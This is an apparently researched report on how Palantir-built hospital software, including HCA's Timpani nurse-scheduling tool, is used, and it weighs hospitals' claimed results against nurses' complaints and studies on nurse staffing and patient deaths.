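Cleveland Clinic was running Hospital 360 and Staffing Matrix at its main campus and three other hospitals, Hillcrest, South Pointe and Euclid. The system has 23 hospitals (Cleveland Clinic, 2025). OR Stewardship covered the clinic's orthopedic and head and neck departments throughout Ohio. The clinic planned further projects, so the software may have spread since then.

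The clinic's article describes the results only through statements by its staff, without figures. Shannon Pengel, the chief nursing officer at the main campus, said managers used to spend a lot of time pulling information from several sources, and that the work was now "not only quicker, but more accurate." Nelita Iuppa, another nursing executive, said knowing staffing levels days ahead meant fewer last-minute changes.

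One screen is probably quicker than a round of phone calls. The claim about accuracy is harder to judge, because the clinic didn't compare its forecasts with the number of patients who came, or with the old forecasts. Everyone the article quotes is an executive, a senior manager or a surgeon. Pengel and Iuppa are well placed to know whether the system saves managers time, but a nurse might have a different view of whether it sends the right patients to the ward.

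### Tampa General Hospital

Tampa General, a Florida hospital with about 1,000 beds, has published many more numbers. It began using Foundry in 2021, and by June 2024 it had gone from one use of Palantir's software to more than a dozen. That month, it announced that it would also adopt AIP (Tampa General Hospital, 2024). It planned to build large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, into tools that help staff decide which patients qualify for a service and who should get it first.

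Some uses of joined data sets have little to do with beds. In the summer of 2024, a cyberattack disrupted Tampa General Hospital's blood supplier. Scott Arnold, the hospital's chief information officer, said his team used Palantir's software to build an app within "a couple of hours" that showed what blood the hospital had, where it needed to go and which units would expire first (MedCity News, *How Tampa General Hospital's Partnership with Palantir Is Shortening Its Innovation Timelines*, 2025).

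The hospital's main claims in 2024 were that it had cut the time to place patients by 83%, holds in the recovery area after surgery by 28%, and the average stay of sepsis patients by 30%. A hold is a patient who is ready to leave the recovery area but has no bed to go to. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Tampa General Hospital (2025) repeated all three figures eighteen months later and added a 30% improvement in MRI turnaround time.

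The hospital and Palantir supplied these results themselves, and neither press release gives the period or starting value behind each percentage. The hospital started in 2021, so if it compared later years with the worst months of the pandemic, some of the improvement would have come without any software. The repetition of exactly the same percentages also suggests that the hospital measured them once and kept using them.

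The 83% figure may overstate how much sooner patients get a bed. If "placing" a patient means choosing a bed, software could cut the task from an hour to ten minutes while the patient still waits for the previous occupant to leave and a cleaner to finish. Holds, which are closer to what patients experience, fell by 28%. A fall of that size, if real, would be a substantial benefit because a full recovery area can delay the next operation.

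The hospital's most dramatic claim is about sepsis. Its Sepsis Hub combines vital signs, lab results and clinicians' notes to flag patients at risk, and TechSpot's *Palantir system helps Florida hospital save 886 lives* gives an estimate of 886 lives saved since August 2022. The software alerts a rapid response team, which decides on treatment, according to International Business Times UK's *Palantir AI Software Saved Nearly 900 Lives at One Florida Hospital*.

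A hospital can't count prevented deaths directly, so it has to estimate how many patients would have died without the tool and subtract the number who did. The result depends heavily on the comparison it chooses. In Becker's Hospital Review's *How Tampa General is boosting efficiency through analytics*, Arnold also attributed the shorter stays to the use of Palantir's analytics to make sure that staff followed the sepsis protocol. That would be useful, but it is different from detecting sepsis before a doctor does. International Business Times UK cites a study of COMPOSER as further support, but COMPOSER is a separate AI sepsis model from the University of California, San Diego, so its results can't show that Palantir's tool works.

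One set of results doesn't belong to Palantir at all. Tampa General Hospital's *TGH Care Coordination Center*, a web page about its command center, credits the center with four improvements:

- $40 million in savings
- 20,000 fewer excess days in the hospital
- 25% less emergency room diversion, which means sending ambulances elsewhere
- the equivalent of 30 extra beds

The page describes the center as a partnership with GE Healthcare, "enhanced" by Palantir's AI. Tampa General Hospital (2020) published the same four figures in October 2020, the year before it started working with Palantir, and attributed them to GE's software. A reader of the current page could easily credit them to Palantir instead.

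Palantir's opponents have also published figures from England, where the National Health Service has a Palantir data platform. In *NHS trusts operating on fewer patients with Palantir FDP, warns Foxglove*, Adshead (2026) reported data from the campaign group Foxglove. According to the data, about 30% of the English hospitals that use the platform's scheduling tools were carrying out fewer procedures than before they adopted them, while about 70% were carrying out at least as many. Like Tampa General's percentages, these figures don't establish the software's effect, because a hospital's output can change for many other reasons.

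### Which hospitals use it, and for what?

Palantir told MedCity News in February 2025 that Cleveland Clinic and Tampa General were its first health customers and that it had added more than 20 since. Its opponents have identified about half that number by name. The table groups them by use, and some appear more than once. It draws mostly on the factsheet by Popular Democracy and AFSC and on the hospitals' own accounts.

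| Use | Customers |
|---|---|
| Beds, transfers and discharges | Cleveland Clinic, Tampa General, Nebraska Medicine (discharges), Mount Sinai in New York (according to petitioners) |
| Nurse scheduling and staffing | HCA, Cleveland Clinic, Tampa General, Option Care Health (home infusions), Mount Sinai (according to petitioners) |
| Operating rooms | Cleveland Clinic |
| Sepsis detection | Tampa General, Lifepoint Health |
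| Insurance and billing | MaineHealth, Nebraska Medicine, Tampa General, New York City Health and Hospitals (former customer) |
| Summaries of a patient's care | Hospital for Special Surgery |
| Joining and analyzing data generally | Lifepoint Health, Mount Sinai |

The petitioners' claims come from *Mount Sinai*, a Change.org petition against the hospital's partnership with Palantir. The factsheet confirms that Mount Sinai uses Foundry for "data analytics and hospital operations," which may or may not cover beds and staffing.

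The list is incomplete, according to the factsheet itself, and hospitals can also get Palantir's software through another supplier. TeleTracking, which sells hospitals software for tracking beds and patients, is combining its product with Palantir's, according to its *The Next Generation of Our Healthcare Operations Platform*. A hospital using the combined product might have no contract with Palantir, and its nurses would probably see only TeleTracking's name.

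Hospitals are a fairly small part of Palantir's business. According to the factsheet, health care made up about 7% of the company's revenue in 2024, or $194 million. But Palantir told MedCity News that health care was the fastest-growing part of its business.

### Does Palantir "manage" a fifth of US hospital beds?

Popular Democracy and AFSC also state that Palantir "manages 21% of hospital beds in the U.S.," and attribute the figure to company executives. Their endnote cites an April 1, 2025, *Forbes* article by Amy Feldman about Palantir's lawsuit against the startup Guardian AI, but the accompanying link leads to an unrelated *Forbes* column from November 2025.

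The article seems to have contained the number, since a summary of it does. *Palantir Sues Y Combinator Startup Guardian AI Over Alleged Trade Secret Theft* (2025), published on Best of AI, a site that collects AI news, describes Palantir's software as "managing 21% of U.S. hospital beds as of August 2024." The summary gives no source for the number and notes that neither Palantir nor its lawyers had commented on the lawsuit. The number still probably came from the company, perhaps through an earlier statement or the court papers, since outsiders would struggle to calculate it. It was almost two years old when the factsheet repeated it in the present tense.

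In February 2025, a Palantir spokesperson also told MedCity News that the company "works with" more than 30% of US health care providers, measured by beds. In two Palantir executives' biographies, the share is based on hospital admissions instead. ViVE's *Drew Goldstein*, a conference speaker page, puts it at more than 17% of the US health system, and the Milken Institute's *Jeremy David* puts it at more than 16%.

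The share of beds rose from 21% to 30% in only six months. Palantir may have signed several large hospital chains in that time, but a looser definition would also raise the figure, and "works with" covers more than "manages."

The simplest way to get a number this large is to add up all the beds of every hospital system that has a contract. Cleveland Clinic would then contribute all 6,728 of its beds, although Hospital 360 was running at only four of its 23 hospitals when the clinic described it. HCA would contribute a very large number because of Timpani, which schedules nurses and doesn't choose patients' beds. Bot Mutiny's *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026) cites a *Wired* report that Timpani was at roughly 130 of HCA's 190 locations. MaineHealth's beds would count because Palantir's software helps it deal with insurers. New York City's public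 hospitals would have counted too, under a contract that The Intercept (2026) says was for recovering insurance money.

The 21% is probably the share of beds in hospital systems that were Palantir customers in August 2024. This is a guess, because Palantir hasn't explained its method in any of these statements, but it fits the phrase "by beds" well. The share of beds for which its software recommends a patient must be smaller, and could be much smaller. Both sides have a reason to prefer the larger number, because it makes Palantir look successful to investors and threatening to its opponents.

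Some American hospitals whose parent company has a contract could be counted as customers without using the software. This happened in England, where 29 hospital trusts, the public bodies that run the country's hospitals, appeared on a list of those benefiting from Palantir's platform but said they didn't use it, according to a *Guardian* investigation summarized in *Palantir NHS data platform unused at 29 trusts listed as benefiting* (Stanciuc, 2026).

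### The complaint about infection rooms

Jennifer Lloyd, who took part in the September 30 march in San Francisco, made the nurses' most specific complaint about bed placement. She told Gazetteer SF that hospitals using Palantir's software have "so many errors" and that the software often assigns infection rooms to patients who don't need them. When infectious patients then arrive, she said, "we don't have beds for them."

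This would be a serious fault because hospitals have a limited number of rooms for isolating contagious patients. If the wrong patients fill them, someone infectious has to wait in the emergency department, or staff have to move another patient first.

It is unclear whether Lloyd was describing Palantir's software at her own workplace. She works for Adventist Health Primary Care in San Luis Obispo, and Popular Democracy and AFSC don't list Adventist Health as a Palantir customer, though their list has gaps. A primary care practice also wouldn't normally assign hospital beds. Lloyd said "we," so she may also have worked on a ward, or she may have been repeating what colleagues had told her. The article doesn't name any hospital where the errors happened or any Palantir product that caused them.

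The error is plausible. If a patient's test comes back negative and nobody removes the isolation order from the record, software that relies on the record will keep recommending an isolation room. But a person working from the same record could make the same mistake, and a full hospital might knowingly use an isolation room because it is the only empty one. To blame the software, investigators would need to know what it recommended, what staff did next and how often the problem occurred before the hospital installed it. Without that information, Lloyd's account is a good reason to investigate but only weak evidence of a widespread fault.

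Natasha Kaur, a marcher who works in the Kaiser system, wanted Palantir out and worried about AI pulling nurses off shifts, but Kaiser isn't on the factsheet's list either. The marchers weren't sure whether their own hospitals used Palantir's software. This weakens their claims about the company in particular, because a nurse who doesn't know who made a program can't reliably blame its maker.

It also partly supports the nurses' complaint that hospitals bring in AI without telling them enough. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, drew on focus groups with nurses and called the spread of AI through health care "seemingly covert." Hospitals could settle much of this by telling their nurses which programs each ward uses and who made them.

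## How does HCA's scheduling tool Timpani work, and what do nurses say is wrong with it?

HCA presents Timpani as a fairer way to assign shifts that also saves managers many hours. Nurses say it leaves shifts understaffed, overlooks their training and takes decisions away from people who know the ward. Much of the dispute is about who sets the number of nurses. Even excellent schedules will leave a ward understaffed if management employs too few nurses or sets the program to plan for too many patients per nurse.

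### From a nurse's preferences to a posted schedule

Mangesh Patil, HCA's chief analytics officer, said in Becker's Hospital Review's *The ‘immediate value’ of AI at HCA* that the company's nursing leaders named staffing and scheduling as their biggest challenge. HCA began working on the problem with Palantir in January 2023, according to Becker's *How HCA Healthcare, Palantir use data to generate nurses’ schedules*, and launched Timpani at its first hospitals that year.

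The program works from three main kinds of information:

- Nurses' preferences, such as days off and time for training, which they can enter on their phones.
- A "talent profile" of each nurse, covering skills, license and experience.
- A forecast of how many patients each unit will have.

The talent profile began as a sort of baseball card for nurses, according to HCA Healthcare's *Meet the Innovators* profile of Susan Patton, an executive who helped design it. The final version uses the nursing scholar Patricia Benner's theory of how nurses progress from novice to expert. The talent profile allows Timpani to mix new and experienced nurses on every shift.

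Nurses usually call Timpani "AI," which is a fair description of its forecast, made with machine learning (software that finds patterns in past data). But the schedule itself comes from "a rules-based logic algorithm," according to another article in HCA Healthcare's *Meet the Innovators* series. People write the rules, which might forbid a day shift straight after a night shift, and the program searches through millions of combinations for the schedule that fits best. So managers or engineers made some of the decisions that seem to come from AI when they wrote the rules.

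The schedule covers 28 days, and a manager reviews it. Chesaney Leach is a director at TriStar Hendersonville, a Tennessee hospital where HCA tries out new tools. In *Innovative Nurse Scheduling Solutions Transforming Patient Care* (2025), an article in HCA Healthcare's magazine, she says she promised nurses worried about machine errors that she would check the schedules herself.

Once the schedule is out, Timpani also helps with staffing, which Patil called "intelligent staffing decision support." HCA gives little detail about this part, but the phone app notifies nurses when a unit needs help so that they can pick up an extra shift.

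### How far it has spread, and how much time it saves

Timpani was running at nine hospitals by about the end of 2023, and HCA planned to add 41 more. Timpani reached 50 hospitals in 2024, according to HealthTrust's *Leveraging data & technology for transformative healthcare solutions*. In April 2025, HCA said that about 7,000 employees used it daily and that it would probably reach more than 100 sites by the end of the year.

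Recent sources disagree on how many HCA hospitals use Timpani. In May 2026 Michael Schlosser, HCA's chief transformation officer, said on *AI at Scale* (2026), a podcast from the health policy research organization KFF, that the company had rolled it out to 130 hospitals. But Justice put the number at "nearly 80" in *How HCA Healthcare uses scale to improve patient care*, an article for the American Medical Association. Both sources give HCA's patient encounters as about 47 million a year, so they probably date from around the same time. HCA may have installed the tool at 130 hospitals while only about 80 fully use it. HCA has roughly 190 hospitals, so 130 would be about two-thirds of the chain and 80 about two-fifths.

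HCA's claims about how much time Timpani saves have become a little more modest as the tool has spread. In June 2023, two HCA managers told a Palantir customer event that Timpani had cut scheduling work from 10–20 hours a month to one. HealthTrust later gave an average cut from 15 hours to three. In June 2026, Schlosser's paper *HCA Healthcare's strategic approach to scaling artificial intelligence* reported two to three hours per scheduling cycle at one site. That figure is for an AI tool used in more than 1,000 nursing departments, which is almost certainly Timpani.

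Schlosser gave a likely reason when he told KFF that Timpani was "a little bit of a cautionary tale." He said managers didn't fully accept its schedules and edited them to look more like their own, which used up some of the time the tool had saved. He thought HCA had underestimated how much scheduling depends on the personal relationship between a manager and her nurses. As an executive in charge of the product, he had little reason to invent this problem, so his account is some of the best evidence about how Timpani works in practice.

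A cut from 15 hours to three would still be a large saving for a manager. But HCA's magazine reported in 2025 that the tool had saved nursing leaders "hundreds of hours" since 2023, which is surprisingly little, since 50 units saving 12 hours each would save 600 hours in a single month. Either the magazine greatly understated the savings or most managers saved much less than the average suggests. All these figures come from HCA or organizations close to it (Schlosser used to be HealthTrust's chief medical officer), and they measure managers' time, not whether shifts had enough nurses.

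### A 30-bed ward, with invented numbers

Suppose a 30-bed medical ward has a target of one nurse for every four patients. Three weeks ahead, the program forecasts 24 patients for a Tuesday day shift, so it schedules six nurses (24 ÷ 4 = 6). If the ward has 24 patients with ordinary needs that Tuesday, six nurses are enough. The table shows what happens when one thing changes. All the numbers in the example and the table are invented.

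| Change | Nurses scheduled | Nurses needed | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ward has 28 patients, four more than the forecast | 6 | 7 | 28 ÷ 4 = 7 |
| Six of the 24 patients are so sick that each needs twice the usual care | 6 | 8 | 18 + (6 × 2) = 30, and 30 ÷ 4 = 7.5 |
| Four patients need a treatment that only specially trained nurses can give, to two patients each | 6, with one trained | 6, with two trained | 4 ÷ 2 = 2 |
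| Management raises the target to six patients per nurse | 4 | 6 by the old target | 24 ÷ 6 = 4 |

A forecast that is four patients too low is an ordinary error that any manager planning three weeks ahead could also make. With six nurses for 28 patients, four of the nurses would have five patients each. The hospital can fix this by finding a seventh nurse that day, if it has someone to call and is willing to pay for the shift.

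Leaving out acuity, or how sick the patients are, causes a bigger problem in this example. The program counts 24 patients correctly but still schedules two nurses too few. HCA mostly describes its forecasts in terms of patient volume or how busy a unit will be. "Busy" could include acuity, but HCA doesn't explain how it measures busyness.

The missing specialist is a problem with the data on nurses. The talent profile should prevent it, but only if it is up to date and detailed enough. A novice-to-expert scale would not be enough by itself, because a nurse with 20 years in surgery would rate as an expert but may never have given the treatment these four patients need.

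When management raises the target, a ward can go from six nurses to four even though the software's forecast and arithmetic are correct. A manager using a spreadsheet and the same target would also have scheduled four. Nurses would be wrong to blame the algorithm for this shift, but HCA would be just as responsible for it.

The size of the team matters too. Six nurses a day for 28 days makes 168 shifts. A nurse who works three 12-hour shifts a week covers 12 of them, so the ward needs 14 nurses for its day shifts. If it employs only 12, they can cover 144 shifts, and no schedule can fill the other 24 without overtime or outside help. Schlosser said HCA programmed Timpani "to take whoever the team is you have" on a unit and spread it more evenly. An even spread would leave this ward one nurse short on 24 of the 28 days. Nurses working those days could easily think the software recommends too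 few people.

HCA's workers were complaining about short staffing before Timpani existed. *New national survey of nurses and healthcare workers at HCA hospitals* (2022), by another union, SEIU, found that nearly 80% of more than 1,500 respondents thought short staffing was jeopardizing patient care. That percentage may overstate the normal situation, because the survey came during a surge of COVID-19 and SEIU represents hospital workers. An HCA nurse named Drummond blamed people rather than software in her testimony to the US Senate's health committee, describing "Management's intentional short staffing" and the patients she had watched die because of it.

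### "A skeleton crew"

At the Asheville protest, Rebecca Speas, the cardiac nurse from Mission Hospital, said that Timpani often recommends "a skeleton crew" for a shift and doesn't consider nurses' specialized training, Cardinal & Pine reported. Mission's spokesperson, Nancy Lindell, replied that the union "inaccurately describes" the tool. She wrote that it reduces administrative work, helps to "optimize patient care teams" and accommodates nurses' preferences.

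Speas didn't identify a shift where Timpani had recommended too few nurses, and Lindell didn't say how many patients per nurse it plans for. Speas was speaking secondhand, because she had been told that her hospital didn't have Timpani yet. She may well have heard about it from union colleagues at other HCA hospitals.

Lindell has the stronger case on training, at least on design. HCA built the talent profile to take account of skills, and its magazine says nurses asked for the mix of experience and licenses to be a priority. But a well-designed tool can still have bad data, and Speas complained about the results.

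*HCA nurses raise questions over AI-enabled scheduling tool* (Twenter, 2026) is the broadest report of nurses' views on Timpani. Nurses had raised staffing concerns at multiple HCA locations, according to the report, and said the tool ignored their shift preferences. Complaints from several places are harder to blame on one bad manager. HCA's magazine quotes Lenora King, a licensed practical nurse at UCF Lake Nona Hospital in Florida, who summed up the tool as "convenience." She needed a couple of weeks to get used to it and then found it better than the old system. King may have been sincere, but a company magazine was unlikely to print the opposite view.

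AFSC (2026) wrote that nurses had reported "unsustainable and faulty nurse schedules." This could mean, for example, that a schedule has too few nurses, or that it has the right number every day but exhausts them by switching them between day and night shifts.

According to WGCU's *Nurses from HCA facilities to protest use of Palantir app* (2026), nurses from HCA hospitals around the country planned a protest in Tampa for December 2, 2026, and claimed that HCA was using Timpani to employ fewer nurses. That week the union also released a 13-page report, *Programmed to Understaff*, which Targeted News Service listed on December 4.

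HCA has publicly given other aims for Timpani, mainly saving managers' time and deploying nurses evenly. Schlosser told KFF that the company's technology investments must make money as a whole but that each tool needn't, and his examples of tools that should pay off were in supplies and billing. Patil did say that Timpani gives HCA better insight into "labor, productivity." A company that wanted to cut staff would want this information, but so would almost any hospital. The hours of nursing care per patient before and after each hospital adopted Timpani would be much better evidence than either side's statements about motives.

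### Ignored preferences and the 98% figure

HCA has answered the complaint about preferences in its magazine, which said in 2025 that nurses who asked not to work on a particular day got their wish 98% of the time.

The 98% figure and what nurses told Twenter could both be true, because the figure covers only days off. A nurse could get every day off she asked for and still be given night shifts when she wanted day shifts, or work more weekends than before. HCA also didn't say how often managers granted requests before Timpani, so 98% may or may not be an improvement. Turning down 2% of requests could still leave many people unhappy. If each of the 7,000 daily users asked for four days off in a month, which is an invented number, HCA would turn down 560 requests.

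### Local managers and the office in Nashville

National Nurses United says that Timpani removes local managers from staffing decisions and replaces them with "a centralized office in Nashville," where HCA is based. Lindell responded that nurses and nurse leaders use the tool as a resource and that it "does not independently make scheduling decisions."

Her answer is well supported when it comes to scheduling. HCA has said since 2023 that a manager reviews each schedule. Schlosser's story about managers who rewrote the schedules makes this much more believable, because they couldn't have done so if an office in Nashville had taken over scheduling.

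The union was talking about staffing, though, and a manager might be able to choose which six nurses work on Tuesday but not to add a seventh. In its descriptions of Timpani, HCA doesn't say who sets that number. Headquarters could control it without an office full of people, by entering a target that every hospital's schedule has to meet. The union hasn't shown that this happens, but Lindell's statement doesn't rule it out.

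Managers may also lose some of their freedom in practice. Schlosser described their edits as a loss of value, so HCA presumably wants fewer of them. Wells and Park's report on AI in nursing, which has a chapter on Timpani, opens with a fictional nurse called Susan, who is working a shift she had asked not to work. She has spent all week looking for someone who can override the AI scheduling system and found nobody. Susan is a composite of real nurses' experiences with several kinds of AI, so her story illustrates the complaint but doesn't show how common the problem is at HCA.

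### Which nurses helped create it?

HCA's own accounts support Lindell's statement that nurses helped create Timpani. Ben Spears, who leads the product's development, said his team started with hospital staff, not "a bunch of people in Nashville." One of the data scientists visited Henrico Doctors' Hospital to hear how long schedules took to make.

But the people he heard from there were nursing leaders, and Patil and HealthTrust also emphasize leaders' role. This makes sense for a tool that saves managers' time, but it makes "nurses helped create it" a weaker answer to bedside nurses, since a charge nurse who makes schedules and a new nurse who has to work them want different things. HCA did collect suggestions more widely, and these led to the mobile version, which HCA calls the tool's most popular feature.

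*Tell HCA*, a campaign letter from Medicare4All, presents the same development work as something done to the hospitals, which it calls "a testing ground" for Palantir's software. HealthTrust praised the two hospitals where HCA first tried its new tools as "testing grounds." Both sides therefore agree that HCA tests technology in working hospitals, but they disagree about whether the staff are partners or subjects. The answer could depend on whether nurses who dislike the result can get HCA to change it.

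### Does Timpani use patient data?

Lindell also wrote that Timpani does not "use patient data." This is hard to reconcile with HCA's statements that the tool relies on predicted patient volumes. Forecasting patient numbers requires data, and the obvious source is HCA's records of past admissions and discharges.

She may have meant that Timpani doesn't read individual patients' charts. Daily counts of the patients on a ward, such as 24 last Tuesday and 27 the Tuesday before, come from patient records but contain no names or diagnoses. If the forecasts use only totals like these, her statement is true in the sense most patients would care about, although "does not use identifiable patient data" would have been more accurate.

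Two of HCA's data scientists hinted at something more detailed in HCA Healthcare's profiles. Alexa Zylstra, who worked on Timpani for labor and delivery units, said it helps ensure that "each patient and phase of labor" gets the right level of care. The phase of a woman's labor is clinical information. Timpani might use it only as an average, such as how long each phase usually lasts, but HCA would have to explain whether it does. Grant Swigart described forecasts of "potential patient work intensity to inform staffing needs," though he didn't say they were part of Timpani.

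Using less patient data makes Timpani safer for patients' privacy but worse at estimating how many nurses they need. If it really uses no patient data beyond a head count, it can't distinguish a ward of 24 fairly healthy patients from one where six of the 24 are very sick. Lindell's answer about privacy would then support the nurses' complaint that the software is a poor substitute for clinical judgment.

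Lindell's statement covers only patients, but Timpani holds a lot of information about nurses. HCA has also used it to look for the causes of staff turnover, Becker's Hospital Review reported, and Spears wanted it to identify nurses who go "above and beyond" by picking up extra shifts, as a way to recognize good work. But the same data would show which nurses rarely pick up extra shifts, and a manager could hold that against them. The union says HCA has refused to tell its nurses how it protects their data or their patients'.

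### Is HCA Inspire the same thing?

In Asheville, the two sides disagree about whether nurses already have Timpani. In its April press release, National Nurses United called the tool "Timpani (otherwise known as HCA Inspire)." Lindell said that Mission doesn't use Timpani and that it schedules with HCA Inspire, a separate application. Speas told the *Asheville Citizen Times* that nurses see the name Timpani when Inspire updates or shows an error message.

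According to HCA's own magazine, Timpani Mobile, the phone version, "lives on the HCA Inspire App." Inspire therefore seems to be a general employee app that can contain Timpani along with other things, which probably explains why the union and Lindell describe the relationship differently. The union's "otherwise known as" is too strong, because a hospital could have Inspire without Timpani's schedule generator. Lindell's "separate application" is also misleading without the detail that Timpani Mobile runs inside Inspire.

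The error messages fit this explanation. If HCA distributes the same app everywhere, parts of Timpani could be on a Mission nurse's phone even though nobody has turned on the schedule generator at her hospital. But the messages would also appear if Mission had quietly started using the generator, so they don't show whether it has. A better test would be whether HCA has made talent profiles of Mission's nurses, since the generator needs those profiles.

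Speas was more careful than her union's press release. She said the nurses wanted to make sure Timpani "doesn't get in here," and didn't claim that it was already making Mission's schedules.

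## What does research show about staffing levels and staffing software?

The nurses opposing staffing software argue that patients come to harm when each nurse has more of them to look after, and that software such as Timpani puts fewer nurses on a shift or gives them worse assignments. Large studies from several countries support the first claim well, but researchers have barely tested the second. The closest research suggests that team size matters much more than the scheduling software.

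### One more patient per nurse

*Nurse staffing and education and hospital mortality in nine European countries* (Aiken, Sloane and colleagues, 2014) compared 300 hospitals. It used the records of 422,730 patients aged 50 or over who had common operations, and a survey asking 26,516 nurses how many patients and nurses were on their ward during their last shift. Each extra patient per nurse was associated with 7% higher odds of dying in the hospital within 30 days of admission (95% confidence interval 3% to 11%).

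In the study, 13 of every 1,000 patients died. One more patient per nurse would bring that to just under 14, or about one extra death for every 1,150 patients. Two more per nurse, as on the invented ward where management raised the target from four to six, would bring it to nearly 15. A nurse or manager would struggle to notice a difference this small on one ward, so neither side can settle the question from personal experience.

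When the researchers adjusted only for differences between countries, they found no link between staffing and deaths. The 7% appeared once they also adjusted for the patients' ages, illnesses and operations, and for the hospitals' size and technology. This change is what one would expect if well-staffed hospitals treat sicker patients, but it means that the result depends on how accurately the records showed how sick patients were.

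The Australian state of Queensland provided a better test when it set minimum nurse-to-patient ratios in selected hospitals in 2016. *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) compared 27 of these hospitals with 28 others, before the law and two years after it. The odds of death fell by 11% in the hospitals with ratios and rose by 7% in the others, though that rise could be due to chance. One fewer patient per nurse was associated with 7% lower odds of death, almost exactly the European figure. The researchers also calculated that shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved more than twice what the extra nurses cost.

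Following the same hospitals over time rules out many of the permanent differences between them as explanations for the results. But the hospitals under the law were a selected group and may have been improving for other reasons. The two studies also share several researchers, including Aiken and McHugh, so their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be.

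### Comparing a ward with itself

Newer studies use daily staffing records to compare patients whose ward had fewer nurses than usual with patients whose ward didn't. *Cost-effectiveness of eliminating hospital understaffing by nursing staff* (Saville, Jones and colleagues, 2025) did this for 626,313 patients on 185 wards in England, counting a day as understaffed if nursing hours per patient fell below the ward's average. Each day short of registered nurses during the first five days of a stay was associated with an 8% higher hazard of death (roughly, the risk of dying at any given moment). Earlier English and American research had found an increase of 2% to 3% a day, according to *Costs and consequences of using average demand to plan baseline nurse staffing levels* (Saville, Monks and colleagues, 2020). The studies all link understaffing to a higher risk of death, but the size of the effect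 is still uncertain.

*Hospital Nurse Understaffing and Patient Mortality, Readmission, and Length of Stay* (Morioka, Moriwaki and colleagues, 2026) studied 77,289 admissions to nine Japanese hospitals. It matched each of 28,846 patients who had less nursing than usual for their ward with a similar patient who had at least the usual amount. Of the patients with less nursing, 3.1% died, compared with 2.8% of the others, a difference of about three deaths per 1,000 patients. The average gap in staffing was only half an hour of nursing per patient per day. Death rates were higher when the day shift was short of nurses, but not clearly higher when the evening or night shift was.

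The largest effect comes from Catalonia and is the hardest to believe. *Association Between Nurse Staffing Coverage and Patient Outcomes* (2025), which covers 183,085 patients, reports that those who got more than 90% of the nursing hours their condition called for had a 59% lower risk of death than those who got less. But sicker patients need more hours, so the same number of nurses covers a smaller share of their needs, and they are also more likely to die whatever the staffing level. Illness probably explains some of the difference, and perhaps most of it.

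One of the English results also looks too large. Patients whose first five days were all short of registered nurses stayed in hospital 69% longer, while the difference in Japan was less than a day in a two-week stay. A shortage of nurses can delay discharges, but probably not by that much. Saville and colleagues' estimate that ending understaffing would save hospitals money depends on these shorter stays. Without the savings from shorter stays, they estimate that it would cost £2,685 for each extra year of life in full health, still well under the £10,000 threshold they used for good value.

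None of these researchers assigned nurses to wards at random, which would usually be impractical or unethical. A day with too few nurses may also be a day with too few doctors or an unusual number of emergencies, which can make the shortage of nurses look more harmful than it was. In Japan, before matching, 20% of the understaffed patients had arrived by ambulance, compared with 16% of the others. Matching can adjust for this difference, but only because the researchers measured it. Studies can also underestimate the benefit of extra nurses if managers send them to the sickest patients. A comparison with a ward's usual staffing can't show what happens on a ward that is always short of nurses.

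Even so, the studies used different methods in different health systems, and nearly all found more deaths where nurses were scarcer. The first step of the union's argument is therefore very probably right, but it applies to any shortage of nurses, whatever the cause.

### Can better scheduling make up for a small team?

Researchers at the University of Southampton used a computer model, with a year of data from English wards, to test whether a hospital could manage with fewer nurses by moving them to wherever patients need them most. In the model, each ward starts a shift with the nurses on its roster, minus a few who are sick. The hospital then compares the remaining nurses with the needs of that day's patients, measured with a standard acuity tool. If a ward is short, the hospital first moves nurses from wards with too many, and then tries to hire temporary staff, who are available less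 than half the time.

The table compares three sizes of roster. The understaffing figures come from Saville and colleagues' 2020 simulation, which counts a ward as understaffed if it is more than 15% short of the nursing hours it needs. The costs and deaths come from *Beyond ratios* (Griffiths, Saville and colleagues, 2021), which estimates the deaths using an earlier study of one hospital.

| Nurses on the roster | Patient shifts that were understaffed | Staff cost | Deaths |
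|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of average need | 65% | 10.8% lower | 8.3% higher |
| Average need | 32% | Baseline | Baseline |
| Enough for 90% of days | 21% | 5.5% higher | 4.5% lower |

The smallest roster saved money mostly because shifts went unfilled. Moving nurses between wards hardly helped, because when most wards are short, almost no nurses can be spared. Nurses on loan from other wards worked only 0.2% of the hours. When Griffiths and colleagues assumed the hospital had unlimited temporary staff, the increase in deaths fell to 1.9%, but most of the savings disappeared, leaving 1.6%. Planning for average need also left about a third of patient shifts understaffed, because patients often need more care than the average.

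These results are relevant to Timpani because Schlosser said that HCA programmed it to spread a unit's existing team more evenly. The simulations suggest that if that team is too small, a hospital will often be short of nurses even if it measures patients' needs every shift. This supports the nurses' demand for more staff, but it is weak evidence against the software. The results would count against Timpani if HCA used it to justify smaller teams, as the union alleges.

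Forecasting can still reduce a shortage when extra nurses are available. *From Clinical Risk Prediction to Operational Decisions* (2026) describes a simulated surge of very sick patients in intensive care. A hospital that called in extra nurses only once it was short had a gap of 35 nurse-hours over a day. Using a forecast that accounted for uncertainty reduced the gap to 24 nurse-hours. A real hospital might gain much less, because this was a simulation and the extra nurses were only two hours away.

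### How accurate are the forecasts?

In *Development of a Data-Based Method for Predicting Nursing Workload*, McMahon, Plate and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how many minutes of nursing eight wards at University Hospital Zürich would need three days later. Their best model's errors were 25% smaller than those from assuming that nothing would change. They also used the model to predict whether a ward would need at least one more nurse, at least one fewer, or about the same number, and it was right between 66% and 75% of the time, depending on the category. It predicted that a ward would need more nurses when it needed fewer, or the reverse, in only 0.17% of cases.

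This is good enough to help a manager but not to replace one. A forecast that nothing will change is also easy to beat, and a comparison with the forecasts of experienced charge nurses would have been more informative. Timpani's task is harder because its schedules cover 28 days, and forecasts usually get worse further into the future.

*Estimating Nurse Workload Using a Predictive Model From Routine Hospital Data* (2025) describes a model whose workload estimates came within 5% of nurses' own acuity-based assessments on average. But the model tended to underestimate the heaviest workloads, and two of the wards it underestimated most were a surgical high-care unit and a kidney transplant unit. A hospital that followed it exactly could have about the right number of nurses in total but too few with the sickest patients. The paper recommends using professional judgment alongside the model and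 adjusting its estimates where necessary.

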